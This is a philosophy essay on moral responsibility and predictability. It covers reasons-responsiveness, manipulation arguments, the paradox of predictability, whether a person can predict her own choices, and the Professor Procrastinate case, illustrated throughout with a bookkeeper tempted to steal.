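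Susan Wolf holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, a view that *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) examines in a review of her book. A person who does the right thing for the right reasons has exercised this ability, so she is responsible even if she could not have done anything else. Nobody has much reason to want the power to act against all good reasons. A wrongdoer has not exercised the ability, so we can blame her only if she could have done otherwise. On this view, the friend who could never take the £1,000 deserves full credit, while an equally predictable thief deserves blame only if she could have been honest.

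Wolf's theory also answers Hobart's claim that we blame people for their acts and not for having made their own characters. Wolf replied that we also care whether a person is responsible for being the way she is. Someone whose terrible childhood formed her values may not deserve blame for her acts, even if they express those values perfectly.

It is less clear what a wrongdoer needs in order to be responsible. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Wolf, Susan. Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf's 1980 article held that people are responsible for a wrong action only if the action was not determined. By the time of her book ten years later, she thought a psychological ability to do otherwise was enough, and saw little reason to think determinism ruled it out.

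Fischer and Ravizza argue that the asymmetry is false, and Frankfurt's cases suggest why. Suppose Black stands ready to make Jones rescue a drowning child, but Jones does it unprompted and gets the credit. Now suppose Black stands ready to make Jones hold the child under the water, but Jones again acts unprompted. Jones seems just as clearly to blame, although he had no alternative in either case. Wolf could reply, as other compatibilists do, that Jones's own abilities were intact both times, but this shifts the focus from a person's alternatives to whether her capacities were intact.

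### Testing for responsiveness to reasons

Luther could not do otherwise, and perhaps an addict could not either, yet only the addict seems to have an excuse. Hobart held that a person could have chosen otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to, which does not distinguish the two cases very well. Aune (1967), in *Hypotheticals and 'Can'*, defended analyses of this general kind and accused their critic Keith Lehrer of begging the question. Lehrer replied with the example of someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it reminds him of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. So "he would have if he had chosen to" can be true of someone who could not have done it.

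In a book of 1998, Fischer and Ravizza proposed a better test, which they called *reasons-responsiveness*. It has four parts:

1. Identify the mechanism that actually produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, and ignore anything that played no part in it, such as Black's equipment.
2. Keep that mechanism the same and imagine that the person had different reasons. She must be able to recognize good reasons for acting otherwise in an intelligible pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons.
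3. In at least one such situation, she would actually act otherwise because of the reason.
4. The mechanism must be her own. Roughly, she must have come to see herself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target for other people's reactions to it.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a colleague named Peter, and the auditor is 95% sure that each of them will take $4,000 this month. The bookkeeper has debts, while Peter has a severe gambling compulsion and has run out of money to bet. They would respond differently if their reasons changed. If a relative offered to clear her debts, the bookkeeper would accept and leave the client's account alone. She would probably lose her nerve if the client mentioned that the money was for his daughter's surgery, and she would give up if the firm began to require a second signature. Peter would take the money in all three cases. He would bet whatever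 the relative gave him to clear his debts and then go to the account. He would be horrified to hear about the surgery but make the transfer anyway, and he would forge the second signature.

Both recognize the reasons, but only she changes her conduct in response to them, so she passes the test and Peter fails it, at least for what he does this month. (He may still be responsible for having gone on gambling years ago, when he could have stopped.) They can be equally predictable because the auditor forecasts what they will do in the circumstances they will actually face, whereas the test concerns what they would do in others. If the auditor predicted her by understanding her reasons, he will also know something about what she would do in those other circumstances, but he might learn nothing about that from a statistical forecast.

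Luther also passes. He told the assembly that he would recant if Scripture or plain reason convinced him he was wrong, so his refusal, however predictable, depended on the arguments as he saw them.

A test that requires a response to reasons in only one situation is easy to pass. Luke, the man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors, might run outside if his house were on fire. Alfred Mele raised an objection of this kind, since it seems wrong to hold such a man responsible for missing a wedding next door. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, but they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart and rely on intuition. Addiction raises a related problem. Some treatment programs pay people to pass drug tests, and many patients stop using drugs while the payments last. An addict's conduct may therefore respond to some reasons and not to others, so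 calling him an addict does not settle how responsible he is.

It is hard to tell from very good people's behavior whether they are responsible agents. Dennett imagined a surgeon who makes hardened criminals believe that honesty is the best policy. If they became rigidly obsessed with honesty, he thought, it might be safe to release them, but they would be less than responsible agents. If they could still weigh evidence and arguments, they would be responsible or could become so. Both kinds of patient would behave honestly, so Dennett suggested that we could tell them apart only by trying to shake their belief.

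### When the predictor arranges the outcome

Dennett's surgeon knows what his patients will do because he changed them. In another of Dennett's examples, someone implants in a man named Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is otherwise rational, he will give up the belief as soon as somebody asks for the brother's name. If he keeps believing it despite every contrary fact, he has lost his reason and is not responsible for acting on it. If he has acquired a whole set of false memories, his responsibility depends on whether a reasonable person taking normal care would have discovered the fraud. Dennett thought the manipulator himself made no difference, because a brain hemorrhage or tainted meat could have had the same effect.

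Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* involves a subtler kind of manipulation, which leaves the victim rational. In each case, a man named Plum kills White out of self-interest:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill.
2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and intended this result.
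3. His family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody arranged anything. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature led him to the same reasoning and the same decision.

In every case Plum can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and he does not act on an irresistible desire. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum does not deserve blame in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make Plum deserve blame. If he is right, Plum does not deserve blame in the fourth case, and neither does anyone else whose actions are determined.

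Mele's *zygote argument* (2006) involves designing a person rather than tampering with a living one. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She calculates that if she assembles a fertilized egg from particular atoms inside a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about after careful thought. She makes the egg and never interferes again. Ernie grows up with excellent self-control and does what she foresaw. The first premise is that Ernie is not responsible, because of how he came to exist. The second is that his origin does not differ in any way that matters from the origin of anyone else in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele has remained undecided about this conclusion.

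Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference, which philosophers call a *soft-line* reply. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own may deal with the first Plum, whose way of reasoning is only moments old. It doesn't obviously deal with the second Plum or with Ernie, who have never reasoned in any other way. Another possible difference is that someone else intended what Plum and Ernie did. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem no more responsible if a machine formed by accident replaced the neuroscientists, which recalls Dennett's remark about the hemorrhage. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on skepticism reports a general worry that a difference soft-line replies find in the current cases may be absent from new ones.

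A *hard-line* reply accepts that there is no relevant difference and says that Plum and Ernie can be responsible. Michael McKenna starts with the fourth Plum, whose responsibility is exactly what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about. He argues that nobody should therefore assume that this Plum isn't responsible, and that if the question is open for him, it is open for the other three. Fischer argues similarly about Ernie, starting with a couple who conceive a child in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. He doubts that a goddess's intentions could make the difference between an adult who is responsible and one who isn't. The drawback of this reply is that many people find it hard to believe that Plum deserves blame, although experiments on ordinary judgment complicate that impression.

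The hard line seems more convincing for Ernie than for the first Plum, who would not have killed anyone if the neuroscientists had left him alone that day. A compatibilist can treat the two differently because the neuroscientists, by pressing the button, interfered with someone who already had a way of reasoning, whereas Diana's plan created Ernie, and there was no earlier Ernie for her to interfere with.

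Hume had already considered a designer who foresees everything. He raised the objection that if necessity governs human action, God foresaw and intended every crime when he created the world. God must then take the blame, just as a man who sets off a mine is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse. Hume thought this could not cancel human guilt, because the victim of a large robbery will resent the thief whatever he believes about the universe as a whole. But he admitted that he could not explain how God would escape blame. Thomas Reid went further in 1788, holding that if another being causes someone's choice, the deed is imputable *solely* to that being (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will). Reid needs an argument for "solely", since blaming the auditor would not by itself have cleared the bookkeeper.

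If a freak accident had assembled exactly the same egg and nobody had foreseen anything, Ernie would still weigh the same considerations and reach the same decision. So Diana's foresight by itself seems to give him no more of an excuse than the auditor's gave the bookkeeper.

Foresight does change Diana's own moral position. She chose this egg over others because of what Ernie would do, so if he commits a murder, she planned it and cannot fairly reproach him. Had she not foreseen his act, she would have caused it only in the weak sense in which a murderer's great-grandparents cause the murder.

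Diana's foresight also means she doesn't have to interfere with Ernie's reasoning, because her forecast already includes everything he will learn and how he will respond to it. A controller who could not see far ahead would have to keep adjusting his thinking so that he reached the same decision whatever he learned, and his conduct would then stop responding to reasons. A designer who predicts better has less need to damage the capacities on which compatibilists base responsibility, so it is harder for them to say that the person she designed is not responsible.

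## What happens when the agent is told the prediction

Diana never tells Ernie what she foresees, and the auditor keeps his note in a sealed envelope. If either of them revealed the prediction, the person it was about could consider it when deciding what to do, which might make it false. Philosophers have disagreed since 1950 about whether this limits even a predictor who knows everything else.

### A box that proves every predictor wrong

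A box has a red light and a green light on top, and a button of each color in front. Exactly one light will come on at noon. By 11:59, a predictor must press the button that matches the light it expects. The predictor knows every law of nature and every physical fact, including how the box works, and there is no limit on how fast it can calculate. But pressing either button makes the light of the other color come on, so the predictor will be wrong whichever button it presses.

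Takács describes a box like this in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, adapting an example of Richard Holton's. The box is easy to build, and nothing about it is random. Yet if determinism is true, the state of the world at eleven o'clock settles which light will come on, so it seems that a predictor who knew that state could work out which button to press. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability* and the box a *counterpredictive device*.

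Karl Popper came close to the paradox in 1950, when he argued that no predictor inside the physical world could predict all of its own future. Part of his argument was that a machine cannot contain a complete description of itself. Another part relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a predictor need not answer these undecided questions. It could print an error message instead, and that message would be perfectly predictable.

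In the mid-1960s Michael Scriven described a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong. She has the same information as the predictor and the same ability to calculate, so she can work out the prediction without being told it and do the opposite. Scriven thought this showed that human behavior is essentially unpredictable. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson objected in 1966 that he had assumed without argument that both the person and the predictor could finish their calculations. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so each needs more time if the other does more work.

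The box avoids this objection because it doesn't have to calculate anything. The predictor commits to a prediction by pressing a button no later than 11:59, and the box responds to that button. More time or computing power would not help the predictor.

### Which announcements come true

Rummens and Cuypers give the paradox a simple form. Let P be the announced prediction, A the action, and f the rule by which the agent responds to the announcement, so that A = f(P). The announcement is correct if P = A, that is, if P = f(P). The box does the opposite of what is announced, so f is "not", and the equation becomes P = not-P, which has no solution.

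With two options, there are only four fixed rules that an agent could follow. Here they are for a bookkeeper who hears the auditor's forecast:

| Her rule | Told "you will steal" | Told "you won't steal" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal regardless | Steals | Steals | "You will steal" |
| Stay honest regardless | Stays honest | Stays honest | "You won't steal" |
| Do as predicted | Steals | Stays honest | Both |
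| Do the opposite | Stays honest | Steals | Neither |

Rummens and Cuypers call the rule "do as predicted" a fatalist mechanism and regard it as an exception. They think P = f(P) generally has no solution when an action depends on the prediction. That claim seems too strong given the table, where only one rule in four leaves the auditor with no true prediction to announce. But counting rules does not tell us how often people follow each one.

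Even a bookkeeper who always does the opposite of what she is told she will do is predictable to someone who keeps the prediction from her. The auditor could write "I will tell her that she is going to steal, and she won't" and seal that in an envelope. The engineer could test announcements on the copy of the purchasing agent, running it once with the message that it will split the order and once with the message that it won't. If one of the messages came true in the test, he could send it to the agent itself and expect to be right.

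Forecasts often come as probabilities, and then an announcement can be correct even if it changes what people do. Herbert Simon showed this in 1954 for election forecasts that sway voters, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it in the same year for public predictions in economics. Suppose the auditor tells the bookkeeper that the probability of her stealing is p, and that her chance of stealing after she hears this is 0.9 − 0.6p. The likelier he says the theft is, the more she is stung into honesty. If he announces his private estimate of 95%, her chance falls to 33% and his announcement is badly wrong. If he announces 33% instead, it rises to about 70%. The announcement is right only if

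p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9, and p = 0.5625.

If he told a large number of such bookkeepers that the probability was 56.25%, about 56.25% of them would steal.

Some announced probability will be correct whenever the agent's response is continuous, meaning that the real probability never jumps when the announced one changes slightly. Let f(p) be the chance of the act after someone announces p. Since chances lie between 0 and 1, f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. It must therefore equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and announcing that value of p is correct. A version of the box that accepted probabilities could still make every announcement wrong by lighting green whenever the announced chance of red was above one half, and red otherwise. Its real chance of red jumps from 1 to 0 as the announced chance passes one half, so the two are never equal.

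This helps the auditor less than he might hope, because he would have to know how the bookkeeper would respond to every number he might announce, and a prediction of 56.25% still leaves open whether she will steal.

### What the proposed solutions deny

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) treats the paradox as a conflict between two assumptions: that some process can accurately predict every process, and that some process does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. Most philosophers reject the first assumption, since anyone can build a device that satisfies the second, but they disagree about why the first is false.

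Rummens and Cuypers accept that an observer outside a deterministic universe who knew its initial state and laws could predict everything in it, but they deny that determinism lets anyone inside do the same. A prediction made inside the universe is itself a physical event. The laws and the initial state already fix which button the predictor will press and which light will come on, but nothing guarantees that the two will match. If the predictor finds no answer that works and presses red by default, the green light will come on. Both the predictor and the outside observer can foresee this, but the predictor can't press the green button to report this without changing the result.

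Rummens and Cuypers apply the same reasoning to Alvin Goldman's *book of life*. Goldman suggested in 1968 that a deterministic universe could contain a complete and accurate book about a man's life, and that the man could read it without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers agree that this is possible, but only if every passage he reads happens to describe what he would do after reading it. They think such a book would be a freak coincidence, because the laws of nature do not ensure that one exists.

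Victor Gijsbers denies that putting the predictor outside the universe helps. His argument, as Takács reports it, starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, one could write another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. Gijsbers thinks the paradox of predictability has the same structure. An agent that can carry out the predictor's procedure can get the same answer and act against it, so the procedure will fail wherever the predictor is. Rummens has replied that many versions of the paradox involve nothing undecidable, and that Gijsbers's example is too artificial for us to learn much about people from it. He seems right about the box, which responds to a button and doesn't carry out the predictor's procedure. But Gijsbers's argument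 applies to Scriven's version, in which the person reconstructs the prediction for herself. Takács sides with Gijsbers, mainly because of what happens when predictor and agent are the same person.

Jenann Ismael has proposed two solutions. In her 2016 book, *How Physics Makes Us Free*, she denied that the laws of nature exist in advance for a predictor to know. On this view, which philosophers call *Humeanism* about laws, a law is a pattern in everything that ever happens. If a predictor derives "red" from a supposed law and the box then lights green, the supposed law was never a law, because a real law has to fit that event too. Dorst defends this solution in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* by comparing the laws to a melody, which depends on all of its notes and does not produce any of them. He admits that the solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the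 future when the predictor makes its forecast, and that this is difficult to reconcile with relativity.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, instead denies that anyone inside the universe could have enough information. In Newton's physics, a complete list of past events settles what happens next only if we add that nothing is missing from it, because a body not on the list could have exerted a force. Observation could never establish that nothing was missing. In special relativity, what happens at noon can depend on events whose light has not reached the predictor by 11:59. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, illustrate this with a Larry Niven story in which the center of the galaxy has exploded. Nobody on Earth could learn of the explosion in time from ordinary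 signals, because the deadly radiation travels as fast as they do.

Dorst objects that the predictor does not need knowledge, because it could guess the state of the world correctly. If it then calculated "red" from the correct state and the correct laws, the box would still light green, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Ismael also makes a point that this objection does not affect. The predictor's own announcement is among the causes of what it is trying to predict, so it cannot complete the calculation without first settling what it will announce. For a box on a table, the announcement's effect seems to explain nearly all of the failure, and distant explosions hardly matter.

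Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we don't need to deny that a perfect predictor could exist. In their example, someone correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast, but hearing the prediction leads you to choose not to have them. This description contradicts itself whatever the laws of physics are. The paradox doesn't require determinism, since it also arises for a being who receives information from the future without calculating anything.

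Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know why. He imagines a researcher, Avi, who guesses the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a counterpredictive device, work out from her guess what it will do, and feed it that prediction. If Trey succeeds, Avi must have guessed wrong. Dorst finds it bizarre that Trey's plans should be evidence about matters settled long ago. This may be less bizarre than it looks, because if determinism is true, Trey's envy and his device are themselves consequences of the past state Avi is guessing about, so it isn't surprising that they carry information about it.

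Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting in a way that makes the prediction false, not that prediction has any limit in a deterministic world. He would like it to be true that people are not physical systems and have free will, but he finds no support for this in the paradox. The predictor fails because the box is wired to give only one response to each button, so the failure is no sign that the box is free.

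None of these proposals shows that an ordinary secret forecast must fail. The auditor never claimed to know everything, and the bookkeeper did not see his note or work out what it said.

### Whether knowing the outcome would justify giving up

An ancient argument wrongly concludes that determinism makes effort pointless. According to the argument, if it is already settled that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he needn't call one. But he may be going to recover only because he will call one. Holton accepts that determinism gives us no reason for resignation, but he argues that a parallel argument, which starts from the claim that we can *know* what will happen, is much more plausible. One way to fill in this argument is to imagine that the bookkeeper is certain on the nineteenth that she will steal the next day. It is hard to see how she could then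 seriously consider leaving the money alone, or make plans for a day on which she does.

In a short story by Chiang (2005), people fall into this state after they encounter a machine whose predictions they cannot prove wrong. Doctors remind them that they lived happily before, when their actions were no freer than they are now. The patients answer, "But now I know", and some never speak again.

Holton thinks we can escape this conclusion without giving up determinism, because the paradox of predictability gives us strong reason to deny that people could generally know in advance what they will do. Anyone who is told what she is going to do can make the forecast false by doing the opposite. A machine like the one in Chiang's story would therefore have to fail against a person, or even a simple circuit, that reliably did the opposite of what it predicted.

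This leaves many cases in which a person hears a correct forecast and has no wish to defy it. A man may know that he will visit his mother on Sunday. He still has to buy the train ticket, and it would be silly to skip it on the grounds that the visit is certain. The reply about the doctor seems to work here too, since the man will get there only if he makes the effort. So knowing an outcome need not make effort pointless when the outcome depends on what we do, and Holton's parallel argument may be weaker than he allows. The argument has more force when someone foresees making a choice that she thinks is wrong. But as long as she can still be moved by her reasons against that choice, she has grounds for doubting the forecast.

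### Defying a forecast and being responsible

*The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of Ismael's 2016 book, argues that our ability to act against any prediction we are told gives us a practical kind of freedom that is compatible with deterministic laws. This is intuitive, since a bookkeeper who could prove an auditor's forecast wrong just by closing a file does not seem bound by that forecast.

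But the box does the opposite of every prediction, and nobody would blame it for anything. A person who followed the same rule would not be especially free either. Anyone who knew the rule could get him to do something by telling him that he wouldn't, so he would be as easy to manage as someone who always does as predicted.

A responsible person does not have to defy predictions. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbor repair a garden shed. If he sees no good reason not to, he can go and help, and the prediction does not make him any less free. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Pippa, who is weighing a job in Hong Kong against her present one in Michigan. Her friend Janet is sure that she will stay. Janet doesn't tell Pippa this, but if she did, Pippa could still stay, because her reasons for staying would be just as good as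 before.

Rummens and Cuypers think that people have *take-it-or-leave-it control*. Someone with this control rejects an announced prediction under certain conditions and otherwise lets it stand. She might reject it if she learns that the predictor means to manipulate her, or that the prediction rests on a biological or social influence whose effect on her wants she does not endorse. This control is compatible with determinism, since a physical mechanism could check whether the conditions are met. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that it is an essential part of free agency. It looks very much like a special case of reasons-responsiveness, in which the new information is a prediction. If so, blame depends on whether the person could respond to the reasons the prediction gave her, and she can do that whether or not she proves it wrong.

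### What a warning changes

Suppose the auditor shows the bookkeeper his note on the first of the month. She now knows that someone is watching the account, which gives her a selfish reason not to steal. If she had always thought of herself as honest, she may also learn something about herself, because a man who knows her well expects her to give in to temptation. She has nineteen days to do something about it, such as asking the firm to require a second signature.

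If she steals on the twentieth anyway, she can't say that the temptation took her by surprise. The warning makes it easier to show that she met the epistemic condition, and it gave her an extra chance to avoid the theft. Other things being equal, she seems more to blame than if she had never read the note.

A warning could matter even more to Peter, the colleague with the gambling compulsion. If he hears the forecast on a calm morning, he may be able to give his password to someone else, although the warning would not enable him to resist once he had run out of money to bet. If he could give up the password and decides not to, we can blame him for keeping his access to the account, even if he can no longer stop himself when he makes the transfer.

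The bookkeeper might instead say that she gave up when she read the note. If she inferred that she was bound to steal and so had no reason to resist, she made a mistake, because the forecast still left the choice to her. She has to answer for that mistake, although we may judge her less harshly if she trusted him and was already in despair. If the note had left her unable to act on any reason at all, like the worst affected of Chiang's patients, her condition would excuse her, whatever had caused it.

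The auditor may also be partly to blame. Suppose he knows that the bookkeeper tends to do what people expect of her, and he tells her that she will steal. She does. His forecast was correct, but it would also have been correct if he had told her that she wouldn't steal, and the client would still have his $4,000, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't justify telling her. If a bookkeeper always did the opposite of what was predicted, the auditor could cause the theft by assuring her that she would never steal, and he would then share the blame even though his forecast was false.

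## Predicting one's own choice

The bookkeeper may be able to predict her theft without the auditor's help. She has known herself much longer than he has, and by the middle of the month she could be as sure of the theft as he is. But it is unclear whether she can keep believing this prediction while she is still deciding what to do. It is also unclear whether someone who plans around her own expected wrongdoing is being responsible or making excuses in advance.

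### Putting odds on a choice while making it

The philosopher and decision theorist Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". The auditor can be 95% sure that the bookkeeper will steal, and on the nineteenth the bookkeeper can be too. But on Levi's view, while she is deciding whether to steal, she should not assign any probability to stealing. Wolfgang Spohn had argued much the same in 1977. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, calls this view the strong thesis and contrasts it with a weaker one, that a person who is still deciding cannot be certain what she will choose.

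Levi and Spohn both relied on a standard method of measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and under this method that is your probability for rain.

Spohn noticed that the method fails when the ticket pays out on something you are about to choose. Suppose you would rather stay in than go for a run, but any gain of more than $4 would change your mind. You are offered a ticket that pays only if you run. If it costs $10 and pays $15, you should buy it and run, because you will gain $5. If it costs $4 and pays $6, you should refuse, because you would gain only $2. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, so no single betting rate explains both decisions. Your decision depends on the gain rather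 than the odds because you can make the ticket win by running.

Rabinowicz, who reconstructs the argument with these figures, objects that you can ignore the odds only if you are certain that you will run once you have bought the ticket. Buying the ticket doesn't guarantee that you will run. To be certain of running, you would have to be certain that you will act rationally, and then you could predict your own choice by working out which act is rational.

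Levi's version of the argument goes further:

1. You prefer staying in to running, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you stay in.
2. You now have four options, since you can stay in or run, with or without the ticket. As long as the ticket costs less than $100, the best of them is to buy it and stay in.
3. So you should be willing to pay anything up to $100. Your betting rate for staying in is therefore 1, which means you are certain that you will stay in.
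4. If you are certain that you will not run, running is not really an option for you.
5. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best one, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out.

Levi thought we should avoid this result by denying that you have a probability for staying in. Rabinowicz replies that step 3 confuses being willing to do two things together with being willing to do one of them. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, you might be willing to buy the ticket and stay in, yet refuse to pay $100 for the ticket if you have any doubt about staying in. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that this doubt cannot arise if buying the ticket and staying in is a single option under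 your control. He concludes only that probabilities for your own options would be useless to you while you deliberate, not that having them would be incoherent.

Rabinowicz draws a different lesson, which seems better. Betting is a poor way to measure these beliefs because the offer of a bet changes what you are likely to do, but that doesn't show that you have no such beliefs. He describes a bet that would avoid the problem. You agree on a price and a payout, and you commit to buying or selling the ticket, whichever the other person demands. Since you have no idea which side you will be on, the deal gives you no motive to run or to stay in, and you should accept it only if the price matches your real probability. He admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of what the other person will want.

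Spohn also argued more simply that a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees. If you are lying in bed wondering whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay there is no reason to do either. Rabinowicz thinks the probabilities can still help, because you needn't spend long on an option that looks unattractive and that you are unlikely to choose. They also help explain why people would waver in the puzzle Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will visit, Damascus or Aleppo. The more he leans toward Aleppo, the likelier it seems that Death is there, so he leans back toward Damascus, and then Death seems likelier to be there.

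*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) rejects the strong thesis, that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, partly because of the gaps it would leave in their beliefs. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. He would also lose any earlier estimate once he began to deliberate, despite having learned nothing new. Strangers could estimate what he will do, but he could not, even though he knows more about himself than they do.

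Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote these objections and answer that such gaps are ordinary. Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it until lunch, when she came across new evidence. As she paces the garden afterward, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, but she has not yet settled on another figure. We could say that she still has the old figure at the back of her mind, or that she has none for the moment, but that is mostly a decision about how to use a word. Liu and Price think much of the dispute about choices is like this. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* also treats a related quarrel, over whether intentions count as beliefs, as largely terminological.

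Liu and Price also find a substantive point in Levi's thesis, which they take from Richard Moran. Moran argues that people normally answer questions about their own minds by thinking about something else. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you consider the clouds rather than your psychology. If someone asks what you are going to do now, you consider what to do. Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order it. The second question is odd because he would ordinarily answer it by answering the first.

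Hieronymi thinks a person can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. Suppose your best friend is sure you will adopt a child. You trust her, so you are sure too, but you don't yet see the reasons as she says you will. As you come to see them, you don't need to put her forecast out of your mind. If anything, you will think how well she knows you. This looks like a good counterexample to the claim that you can't deliberate about a choice you are certain you will make. It is also compatible with Moran's point, because your friend's word doesn't replace your own reasons.

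Nobody in this dispute thinks a forecast of the choice you are making now is a reason to make it. James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, calls it a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to" to "I should". So a bookkeeper deciding whether to send a transfer form can't justify sending it by saying she was always going to. But Levi and White both allow her to use a forecast about a *later* choice.

### Predicting instead of deciding

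White describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but he insists that he is only telling you what is likely, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. Something is wrong with this answer even if it is accurate, because he is speculating about what he ought to be deciding.

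Jean-Paul Sartre called this sort of self-deception *bad faith*. As Hieronymi reads him, one kind of bad faith is to pretend that a prediction has settled what you will do, leaving you nothing to decide. Sartre's gambler makes the opposite mistake of treating his resolution to quit as if it had settled the future, when he has to keep it up every time he passes the tables. Moran adds a reason why nobody could live by self-prediction alone. A person who only observed his own mind, taking something like Strawson's objective attitude toward himself, would never make up his mind about anything, and so would have no beliefs or intentions to observe.

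Berislav Marušić bases his theory of promises and resolutions on these ideas. He says we are guilty of "epistemic evasion" when something is up to us and we settle whether we will do it by looking at the evidence instead of the reasons for and against it. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, defends a similar view with two of his examples. In one, a woman who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. In the other, she always keeps such resolutions, but the organizers choose runners by lottery and she has a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But keeping up her training, unlike winning the lottery, is something she can decide to do, and if she views the two chances in the same way, she may cause her own failure.

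Vavova thinks the agent can still use her record to judge how hard the training will be and how to prepare for it. A longtime smoker who ignores the statistics may try to quit in a stressful month with nobody to help. Vavova worries about people who let the odds decide for them. Women hold only an estimated 16.6% of full-time jobs in philosophy, but a student who knows this can try hard while admitting that she may fail, so she does not have to choose between giving up and deceiving herself. In White's example, Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably turn round and walk out. It may still be right for him to go in, because confessing matters so much.

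White also argues that predicting your own conduct need not be evasive. For example, you may want to call your mother on Mother's Day but expect to say something cruel, as you usually do on these calls. If you send an email instead, Marušić's view implies that you are treating what you would say as if it were not up to you. White answers that you are only admitting that you can't settle now what you will say on the call, because you expect to abandon any resolution you make. You would still choose your words, and you can accept full responsibility for them.

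Promises raise a further difficulty, because other people rely on them. Marušić's main example is a woman whose partner is leaving to fight in a war. She knows that people who promise to wait often don't. Marušić thinks that she can responsibly promise to wait anyway, and that a promise to *try* would be no use. If trying includes resisting temptation, promising to try goes against the evidence just as much as promising to wait, and if it doesn't, she has promised too little.

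D’Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, think that a responsible promiser should heed the evidence. A friend with an unreliable car who promises to try to meet your train is warning you to have another way home. Someone who doubts her own willpower can give the same sort of warning, like a piano student who promises her teacher only that she will try to practice for three hours a day. D’Cruz and Kalef conclude that the soldier's partner may promise outright only if she has some reason to expect to do better than others, such as a plan that they lacked. Otherwise she is inviting him to rely on something she has good reason to doubt. (They make an exception for emergencies. If a child will not jump from a burning building until you promise to catch her, you should promise.)

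They agree with Marušić, however, that she may *resolve* to wait whatever the odds, because in resolving she does not ask anyone else to depend on her. This distinction between promising and resolving seems right. It also implies that people who distrust themselves should not accept some jobs. If the firm asks the bookkeeper to take sole charge of the client's account and she expects to steal from it, she can hardly promise to try not to. She should turn the job down or ask for someone to check her work.

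### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example of self-prediction in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), and Schwenkler and Bierson's *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* quotes it at length. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and nothing except himself would stop him. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the review would come very late or not at all, which is the worst outcome.

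Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5 (because somebody else will write a decent one), and accepting without writing is worth 0. Let p be the probability that he writes the review if he accepts. The expected value of accepting is then

10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p,

so declining is better whenever 10p is less than 5, that is, whenever his chance of writing is below one half. If he has finished only one in five of the reviews he agreed to write, p is about 0.2, and accepting is worth 2.

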